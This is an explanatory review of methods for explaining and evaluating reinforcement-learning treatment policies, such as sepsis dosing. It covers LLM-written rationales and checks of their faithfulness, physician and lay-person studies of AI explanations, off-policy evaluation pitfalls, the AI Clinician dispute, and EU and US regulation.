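The 2019 study shows that the ratings depend little on the policy. Its 128 participants rated, among other things, whether each rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. They rated the network's rationales well above randomly chosen ones. But the moves they saw came from human players, so there was no learned policy to understand.

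In a second study, 48 people had more confidence in an agent whose rationales drew on the whole board, while 15 preferred rationales based only on the area around the frog. The researchers had found that an agent could learn to play well from a limited view, so whole-board rationales could mention traffic that such an agent never sees.

### Giving the material to a language model

A language model can write explanations of a policy without being trained on human commentary. Developers put information in its prompt, such as the state, the action, the Q-values, a surrogate tree or, as in *TalkToAgent*, futures from a simulator. The model can then answer questions that no template covers. But it can also fill gaps in that information with reasons drawn from its general medical knowledge, and those reasons may have nothing to do with the policy.

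### One recommendation, written twice

In the made-up dosing policy, a patient with low blood pressure and too much fluid gets a vasopressor. An explanation written from the policy's numbers might be:

> The policy recommends a vasopressor, which has an expected return of 70 points, compared with 45 for waiting and 20 for fluid. If the patient were not fluid-overloaded, the policy would recommend fluid. These scores assume that later treatment also follows the policy.

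A plausible story with no link to the numbers might be:

> This patient's blood pressure has been falling since the morning, and kidney function is starting to decline. A vasopressor will quickly restore blood flow to the organs, so it is the safest choice.

The policy has no record of the morning's pressure or the kidneys, and the story leaves out the overload, without which the policy would have given fluid. Many readers would probably still prefer the story because it gives medical reasons.

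A reader with a list of the policy's inputs could spot the invented reasons. A tester can go further by turning each claim into a prediction and running the policy:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without overload, the policy would give fluid | Remove the overload | It gives fluid, as predicted |
| It gives a vasopressor because pressure is low | Remove the overload but keep the pressure low | It gives fluid, so low pressure is not enough |
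| It responds to a fall since the morning | Look for earlier pressure among the inputs | There is none, so this can't be a reason |

The text should either leave out medical facts that the policy can't have used, such as the danger of fluid collecting in the lungs, or label them as general medical knowledge.

Testers can also give the system that writes the explanations an action the policy did not recommend. If they enter fluid as the recommendation, the template shows that fluid scores 20 and a vasopressor scores 70, so the mistake is obvious. A language model that produces an equally confident argument for fluid would probably justify any action it was given.

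### The Luxembourg benchmark

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, University of Luxembourg, 2025) compared three ways of getting explanations from language models, using 15 situations from a pole-balancing task and 15 from a moon-landing game. The prompts contained the state, the action and a feature attribution score for each input.

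- With a single prompt, the model also received the rules of the game and a list of common mistakes, and reasoned step by step.
- With search, the model criticised, rewrote and scored its explanations over four rounds, and the program kept the best one.
- With fine-tuning, the model first trained on 500 examples per game, which another model, o1-preview, had written and the researchers had checked.

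The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness, which means that it describes the effects of the action correctly and connects them to the goal. They also scored what they call fidelity, which here means that the text mentions the inputs with the highest attribution scores. The average soundness scores for moon landing were:

| Model | Single prompt | Search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
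| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Fidelity scores were similar. Fine-tuning helped the two smallest models most, while search helped GPT-4o slightly more than fine-tuning did. Much stronger models are now available, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

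A more lasting problem is that the scoring method compares the text with attribution scores and the rules of the game, but never tests its claims on the policy. The prompt also calls for an explanation of how the action helps the lander land safely, and an explanation that contradicts this goal scores 0 for soundness. If the policy fired the wrong engine, an accurate explanation could therefore score lower than a false one that justified the action.

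Belouadah and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the scoring. Three models voted on each moon-landing explanation, and their soundness score matched the researchers' 76% of the time. That is only slightly better than always giving the top score, which would have matched 75% of the time because the researchers gave that score to 148 of the 198 explanations.

Weighted kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.77. The judges caught only 66% of the unsound explanations and gave a middle score to one of the 12 explanations that deserved it. They sometimes treated a harmless change of wording as a contradiction, or overlooked vague phrases because a few others were correct and fluent. On a set with extra errors added deliberately, they caught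 80% of the unsound explanations.

The judges ranked the writers in much the same order as the researchers did. A developer could reasonably use the judges to choose between language models, but not to approve an individual explanation for a doctor.

### Checking the text against the policy

Work from 2026 makes the policy itself part of the check. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, introduce a method called FAX:

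1. A language model drafts an explanation using several tools, including feature attribution.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes what supports each one.
3. For each doubtful claim, it chooses a change to the state that should alter the action, or leave it the same, if the claim is true.
4. The program runs the policy on the changed state.
5. The language model keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits the undecided ones or marks them as uncertain.

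They tested FAX on three policies for Crafter, an open-world game. One policy sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game was therefore not enough to explain what a particular policy would do. A separate language model read each explanation and derived five predictions from it about what the policy would do in altered states. The program then ran the policy to see which predictions were right:

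| Method | Correct predictions | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of the tools' output | 20% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plain language model | 14% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the checks | 17% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with general self-review instead of checks | 18% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Language models also rated the explanations for informativeness and fluency from 0 to 1. These ratings would not have shown that most of the fluent explanations were poor guides to the policy. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped, but running the policy more than doubled the share of correct predictions.

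Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX were wrong. The test may also favour FAX, because it uses the same kind of state changes as FAX's own checks. The predictions also differ between explanations, so the test may be easier for a cautious explanation.

In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) test whether a language model understands the task. They use software to calculate the exact probability of success for every state and action in seven small problems, and then to put questions to the language model, such as which action is best or which of two states is safer. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model passed 70%, while a very small one did worse than guessing.

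Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails such tests cannot reliably explain any policy for the task. That claim is too strong if the model only has to put given Q-values into words, which a template can do without any understanding of the task. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee reliable explanations either, because a model that can identify the best action may still invent a plausible reason for a policy's mistake. The method also needs an exact description of the task, which nobody has for intensive care.

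### What physicians did with step-by-step explanations

Two experiments published in 2026 show how people use text from language models in medicine. Both concern single diagnoses, not policies that make a sequence of decisions.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. Each of the other groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

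Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They beat the group without AI by 12.2 percentage points, the group with a bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the group with a list by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians notice GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
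|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with hardly any explanation. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, which may explain part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for GPT-4's errors. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but this comparison left out the cases where format might matter most.

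### Skin images, physicians and lay people

The other experiment is closer to explaining a policy, because one model made the diagnosis and another wrote the reasons. Xu, Hu and colleagues first reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published it on August 4, 2026, as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

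In the first part, 623 lay people judged whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| What they saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
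|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. If a is the share of cases that the AI gets right, the two balance when

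4.8a = 6.5(1 − a)

which gives a = 58%. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so people with written explanations gained more on average. But this treats all errors as equally serious, and missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. The explanations seldom invented features. More often they applied real warning signs, such as an irregular border, to marks where these were faint or unclear.

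In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in more difficult images. AI assistance raised the share they got right by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did, however, bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

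Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and medical students did rely more on the AI in the same task. But the physicians diagnosed only 11.5% of the images correctly without AI, so wrong advice could change few correct answers. They were also less resistant to wrong predictions when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. With written explanations, seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 percentage points.

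In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training. This check may work less well for a dosing policy, because doctors may have no firm dose in mind to compare with the advice.

The finding most likely to carry over is that a persuasive explanation can make bad advice more convincing, as well as good advice. A hospital should therefore test such explanations on doctors, with some wrong recommendations included, before using them. Tone may matter too, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged GPT-4V to sound confident.

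## Explaining the evidence to those who approve a policy

Even an accurate explanation of a dose is no evidence that patients would do better if doctors followed the policy. Hospital managers, safety reviewers and regulators need that evidence before they approve it, and few of them can check the calculations themselves. Zhao proposes that developers give them an "evidence card", a record of what the developers have established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. A short card for the made-up dosing policy, with invented figures, might read:

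| What to show | Made-up dosing policy |
|---|---|
| Whose outcomes the reward counts | Patients' blood pressure and harm from excess fluid; nothing for kidney damage or patients' own wishes |
| Data behind each action | In 400 recorded decisions about overloaded patients with low pressure, doctors gave a vasopressor 240 times, waited 148 times and gave fluid 12 times |
| Departures from practice | The policy always gives these patients a vasopressor; doctors waited in 37% of cases |
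| Uncertainty | Estimated gain of 3 points per patient, but anything from a loss of 5 to a gain of 11 is plausible |
| What it must never do | Recommend fluid for a patient recorded as overloaded; the software blocks this whatever the Q-values are |

The second row matters more than the size of the database. Zhao notes that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state, and here the Q-value for fluid is based on 12 decisions. Zhao also advises against enforcing absolute limits only through large penalties in the reward, because the algorithm can offset a penalty with gains elsewhere.

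Reviewers should also ask whether the developers would get the same policy if they started again. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%, so a committee approving one of these policies would be approving treatment choices that depend partly on the random starting point.

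### Estimating a benefit from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. One common method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen:

weight = product over all steps of [ policy's probability of the recorded action / doctors' probability of that action ]

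estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

Suppose that the records contain three patients. Two survived (+100 each) and one died (−100). The survivors' treatment was unlike the policy's, so their weights are 0.2 and 0.1. The third patient's treatment was more typical of the policy than of doctors, which gives a weight of 1.5. The estimate is

(0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 − 1.5 × 100) / (0.2 + 0.1 + 1.5) = −120 / 1.8 = −67

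The plain average of the three outcomes is +33. The policy looks disastrous because one patient supplies 83% of the total weight, and if that patient had lived, the estimate would have been +100. The effective sample size gives reviewers a warning of this:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1.8² / (0.04 + 0.01 + 2.25) = 1.4

The estimate therefore rests on the equivalent of 1.4 patients. A committee that saw only "−67, from three patients" would not know that.

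Real records have more patients but also more steps. The doctors' probabilities are estimates, and the errors in them multiply with each step. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a patient with 13 decisions is about 3.5 times too high. If a policy always gives one fixed action per state, a single disagreement with the doctors makes a patient's weight zero. When Gottesman and colleagues tested such a policy in 2018, only 25 of 3,855 patients had a weight above zero. (This is a simple count, so it would be three in the example above.) Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common action left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

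The patients who remain may also be unusually healthy. In one of the 2018 comparisons, the policy that seemed to do best was never to give fluid or vasopressors. The estimate for that policy used only patients who had received neither treatment, and the patients doctors leave untreated are mostly less ill.

Developers can instead build a model of how patients respond and use it to calculate the return. These estimates vary less but can be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues' model gave their learned policy a value of about 70, but with their discounting and the usual length of stay, a value of 50 would mean that every patient survived. Reviewers who don't understand the model can still ask what death rate the estimate implies and whether any hospital has ever achieved it.

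People who approve a policy should be wary of a persuasive chart that plots the death rate against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Deaths are usually lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same chart for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got much the same U-shaped curve. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so large gaps are associated with deaths even when the recommendations are worthless.

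These problems remain in current work. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a patient simulator, calls off-policy evaluation "a substantial challenge" and treats agreement between the simulator and the record-based estimate as stronger evidence than either alone. Zhao, however, warns that methods can agree because they share the same assumptions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses separate models to judge the policy and to help choose its treatments, and sets aside 500 patients for the final test, but its result is still an estimate from past records.

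### Showing reviewers the records that matter most

A low effective sample size warns reviewers that a few patients dominate the estimate, but they also need to know whether those patients' records are right. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure each record's influence by removing it:

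influence = estimate without the record − estimate with it

In the three-patient example, removing the patient who died changes the estimate from −67 to +100, while removing either survivor changes it by at most 21 points. A reviewer who has only ten minutes should therefore spend them reading the notes of the patient who died.

The 2020 method flags any record whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5%. If it flags none, the estimate is at least stable. If it flags some, a clinician judges whether each shows a typical response to treatment. Sometimes a flagged record leads to a situation in which no similar patient received the policy's next action. The records then can't support an evaluation, even with expert opinion.

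Gottesman and colleagues tried this with an intensive care specialist on 346 patients with low blood pressure. The policy under review recommended what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The method flagged six of the 6,863 recorded steps. In one, a patient's blood pressure had apparently plunged and nobody had given any treatment. That step had a 29% influence on the estimate. The specialist saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and normal pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was an error or a harmless dip. In another, treatment seemed to come too late after a sudden decline, and the specialist attributed the apparent delay to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these records, the method no longer flagged them.

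The demonstration is convincing, although it involved one specialist and a cautious policy. The method works for faults in a few records, but if doctors' unrecorded reasons for a treatment slightly affect thousands of records, no single record will stand out. A developer could also "correct" only the records that make the policy look bad, so reviewers should see the estimate before and after any changes.

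### The dispute over the AI Clinician's benefit

Researchers estimated the AI Clinician's benefit using weighted importance sampling. Imperial College London said in its announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No patient had yet received treatment on its advice.

Jeter and colleagues noticed that, by the same estimates, a policy of giving no drugs also usually scored better than the doctors. They argued that the method leaves out the hard cases. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have acted differently.

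Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug estimate uses only the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the others. They added that their policy was nothing like the no-drug policy, since theirs recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This explains the odd result, but it also means the method can overrate a policy because of which patients the estimate uses. The estimate for a policy that gives more drugs uses different patients, who may be unrepresentative in some other way. The problem was already known, since three of the AI Clinician's developers had co-written the 2018 paper that found the same pattern for never treating anyone.

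To defend its model of how patients respond, the team also reported that simulated patients under the doctors' usual treatment died at a rate of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. That is a good match, but it tests the model on the treatment it learned from, while the estimated benefit depends on what the model predicts when treatment changes.

### Four hazards and a changed reward

Safety reviewers can ask a narrower question than whether a policy saves lives, namely how often it does something plainly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. The group, which included members of the original team, used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, then counted how often doctors had taken the dangerous action when the situation arose:

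| Hazard | Times the situation arose | Doctors took the dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure: no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure: maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid: no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal or high blood pressure and signs of too much fluid: maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

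The AI Clinician chose the dangerous action significantly less often than doctors for three of four hazards, and the difference was not significant for the other. Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each dangerous action, a figure they found by trial and error, and trained the policy again. Out of 984,269 decisions, doctors chose a dangerous action 21,489 times, the original policy 20,079 times and the retrained policy 18,929 times.

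Listing hazards in advance is a good idea, and a committee can follow the result without knowing reinforcement learning. But the retrained policy still recommended nearly 90% as many dangerous actions as the doctors took. This supports Zhao's warning about penalties, so the software should block any action that is unacceptable.

The comparison with doctors is also less fair than it looks. Doctors most often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and some of those doctors may have been right. Others were caring for dying patients whom the researchers had failed to exclude. The study did not measure whether the "dangerous" actions led to worse outcomes.

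Festor and colleagues also report estimated values of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors, and conclude that retraining made the policy safer with little loss of performance. These values fail the death-rate check. On the AI Clinician's original scale of +100 for survival and −100 for death, 99.5 would mean about one death in 400 patients, and 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died. Neither death rate is believable for sepsis, so a reviewer should disregard these values and rely on the hazard counts.

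### When the estimate repeats the data's mistakes

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested how dividing patient records into equal time steps affects safety, which estimates from records can't reveal. Most medical policies learn from records divided this way, often into four-hour steps. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 2:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 2:24. Both events fall in the same step. To avoid using measurements taken after an action, developers often pair the action with measurements from the step before. The insulin then seems to respond to the earlier, normal reading, and the jump seems to follow the insulin. In real intensive care records, this reversal affected over 70% of the cases in which staff adjusted insulin after an abnormal reading.

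Frost and colleagues then ran a trial on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of some animal studies. They trained some policies on data with its natural timing and others on the same data divided into time steps of various lengths, then let each policy treat simulated patients at irregular intervals. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the treatment it had learned from, but off-policy evaluation on the four-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. With natural timing, the predictions were fairly accurate for the two methods designed to improve on past treatment.

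A test in a diabetes simulator shows that an estimate can look certain and still be wrong when it uses the same distorted data as the policy. Reviewers should ask to see a few patients' original records beside the version the algorithm learned from. The test can't show that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps made its advice worse, because the AI Clinician used a different kind of algorithm and the simulated decisions came at random times, whereas real doctors come sooner when a patient deteriorates.

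### From records to patients

Zhao ranks the evidence for a medical policy on six rungs:

1. Formulation: clinicians and others agree that the states, actions and reward make sense.
2. Identification: the records can support a fair comparison between treatments.
3. Estimation: several methods suggest a benefit, with the uncertainty stated.
4. Stress testing: the benefit survives changes in the reward, the patients and the assumptions.
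5. Prospective study: the policy helps in real use.
6. Lifecycle: it goes on helping, and somebody monitors it.

Zhao recommends that every study state the highest rung it has reached, so that readers don't mistake a simulated result for a clinical one. Few studies reach the fifth rung. Of the 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people.

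*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the three, a proof-of-concept trial of blood sugar control. Another tested brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The third, reported in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), piloted a system that adapts exercises and other rehabilitation for men with incontinence after prostate surgery. Early trials like these mainly show whether a larger trial is worth running.

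For sepsis, the AI Clinician's developers have taken the first steps. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a British register entry, describes a "passive evaluation". According to a trial summary on Syfrah, the team showed batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians, so the advice could not affect anyone's care. The next study was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. Its register entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists a target of 64 participants and a planned finish in June 2023. The entry was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. An observational study of that size could not have shown an effect on deaths.

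Larger randomised trials are easier to run when a bad recommendation does little harm. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran one on encouraging physical activity. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, a trial of text messages for people with diabetes, was fairly small and left long-term health to later studies. Success in trials like these would provide little evidence about a policy that doses vasopressors.

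A policy can also attract attention while still on the third rung. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of a policy for starting the blood-pressure drug vasopressin, notes that such systems are trained and tested on historical data. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a system that recommends drugs for a stomach infection, and warns that nobody should use the system on new patients yet.

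### What the law asks

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information without analysing medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, rather than rely mainly on the software. Software that gives only a dose, with no explanation, would fail the last condition. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and testing. It also says that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, so a policy for treating septic shock would probably not be exempt. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so developers should check the new version. Meeting the exemption's conditions affects who reviews the software, but is not evidence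 that a policy works.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on "high-risk" systems. In the Act as adopted, these include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, as a dosing policy normally would. Three articles concern explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system clear enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions must cover its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks.
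- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers a list of uses that includes emergency triage but not treatment advice in general, so a patient could not usually invoke it over a recommended dose.

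Under the original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. Articles 13 and 14 were to apply from the same day for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing Articles 13 and 14 to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. A hospital should confirm the dates in the current text of the Act before planning around them.

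Both legal systems rely heavily on a professional who can check the advice and reject it. Habli and colleagues argue that if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, the software adds little, and if they don't, they are accepting its advice blindly. They conclude that nobody can establish the software's safety in isolation, because the doctor is part of the system. The evidence for approval should therefore include tests of what doctors do when the advice is wrong.

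## Testing whether people understand the policy

Developers have to decide what an explanation should enable people to do before testing what doctors do with bad advice. A nurse may need to predict the made-up dosing policy's next recommendation, while a committee may need to spot the patients it treats badly. Researchers seldom test either. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

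### Choosing a task

Gyevnar and Towers argue that a good explanation changes what people can do, and that researchers should measure this directly. Their suggestions, together with tasks from other studies, give five possible tests of the dosing policy:

| What people should be able to do | Question or task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | "What will the policy recommend for this patient?" | Easy to guess if one action is common |
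| Name the goal | "Which of these four rewards did the designers use?" | Needs several policies trained on different rewards |
| Pick the better policy | "Which of these two versions would you use?" | Needs a reliable score for each version |
| Find a fault | "Which patients does the policy treat wrongly?" | People who expect a fault may invent one |
| Perform better with the policy | Treat simulated patients with and without it | People can do well without understanding it |

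Most earlier studies asked people to predict the policy's next action. This test can't be used with explanations that state the action, because they give away the answer. It also shows little about whether people understand what the policy is optimised for in the long run. A nurse who had memorised the four rows of the dosing policy could predict every action without knowing whether the reward takes kidney damage into account.

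Researchers can test understanding by asking people to name an agent's goal. They can train several agents in the same game with different rewards, so the question has a known right answer. They can also ask about sub-goals, such as crossing a bridge to protect someone, but sub-goals have no agreed definition, so somebody has to label them by hand.

### What ratings can measure

Studies with participants often ask only how satisfied people are or how well they think they understand. These ratings are easy to collect, and a hospital needs to know whether staff will tolerate a new display. But the answers depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. An explanation that makes people confident but wrong may also be worse than no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring accuracy as well as collecting ratings, because comparing the two reveals which people are confident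 but wrong.

Recent work still mixes tests of understanding with ratings of trust. In *ReShap*, participants use an agent's readable policy to work out its next action, which tests whether they understand it. They also watch clips of the original and the readable policy and rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. The paper calls this "trust calibration", but well-calibrated trust rises and falls with how well an agent performs, and a rating alone can't show that. Ratings may not predict behaviour either. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found no correlation between how useful intensive care doctors rated an explanation and how closely they followed the advice.

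### Measuring reliance on advice

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a doctor can distrust a system and still follow it on a busy night. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured reliance by behaviour. It defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, most clearly when people would have avoided the mistake on their own. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Someone who follows every recommendation of a very accurate system will get good results, but they aren't relying on it appropriately, because they would follow the bad recommendations too.

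The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's decisions match the system's. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this includes cases in which people would have made the same decision anyway. Many researchers therefore ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses only cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, and calculates two rates:

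relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice correct

relative self-reliance = correct decisions kept / cases where the person was correct and the advice wrong

Suppose two doctors each review 40 patients. Each initially agrees with the advice for 20 patients and keeps those decisions. For the other 20, the advice is right 12 times and the doctor's initial decision is right 8 times.

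| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Final decisions that match the system | 35 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 63% |

The two doctors match the system equally often. But Doctor A switches to the system's advice in three-quarters of the cases where they first disagree with it, whether the advice is right or wrong, while Doctor B can usually tell which advice is right.

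For a dose, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

influence = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees advice of 300 and settles on 200, the influence is (200 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative score means they moved away from it. The score is undefined when the initial dose equals the advice, and it exaggerates small changes when the two are close. A doctor who goes from 290 to 310 on advice of 300 scores 2, although the dose has barely changed.

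Influence doesn't show whether doctors were right to follow the advice, so a hospital should average it separately for good and bad advice. An average of 0.5 for both would mean that doctors moved, on average, halfway toward the recommendation whether it was good or bad. In sepsis, where nobody may know the best dose, developers could use cases in which specialists agree that the advice is dangerous as the examples of bad advice.

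Asking for an initial decision may also change the result. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for one decision before showing the AI's advice and another afterwards. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* did the same, and doctors changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's dose. But on a ward, the advice may already be on the screen when the doctor arrives. Xu and colleagues found that physicians were worse at resisting wrong diagnoses when they saw the AI's answer first, so a test that asks for an initial decision could underestimate overreliance.

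### Making the comparison fair

A control group shows how much people would have understood without the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, or one that learns only what the agent will do next. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps and plain screenshots helped people equally in predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do. If everyone had seen the maps, the researchers might have credited the maps for what people could work out from the game itself.

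The test should also use situations that the explanation didn't cover, or it may measure only memory. For the dosing policy, a developer could explain three of the four rows and ask about the last, an overloaded patient with normal pressure. People who understand that the policy treats only low pressure will answer "wait", while those who think overload itself calls for a vasopressor will get it wrong. Using equal numbers of questions for each action would also help, because someone who always answered "wait" would then be right only a third of the time, not 72%.

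The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two averages is

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A difference of one standard deviation needs 16 people per group, and a difference of half a standard deviation needs 64. Few hospitals could spare 128 intensive care doctors, so they may have to give each doctor several kinds of explanation in random order. This takes fewer people, but what a doctor learns from one explanation can affect their answers about the next.

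The other main difficulty is time. Anderson and colleagues brought 124 people into a laboratory for two-hour sessions. Towers and colleagues tested 100 people online, and half of them finished within about 14 minutes, but several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing. Online studies also need a way to catch people who aren't paying attention. Boggess and colleagues used attention checks and paid bonuses in their study of robot teams.

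### Reward bars, saliency maps or both

In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, only reward bars and saliency maps together significantly improved people's descriptions of the agent. Bars may still help on their own, because with about 31 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real benefit of half a standard deviation about half the time. People who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps fell just short of significance (p = 0.086).

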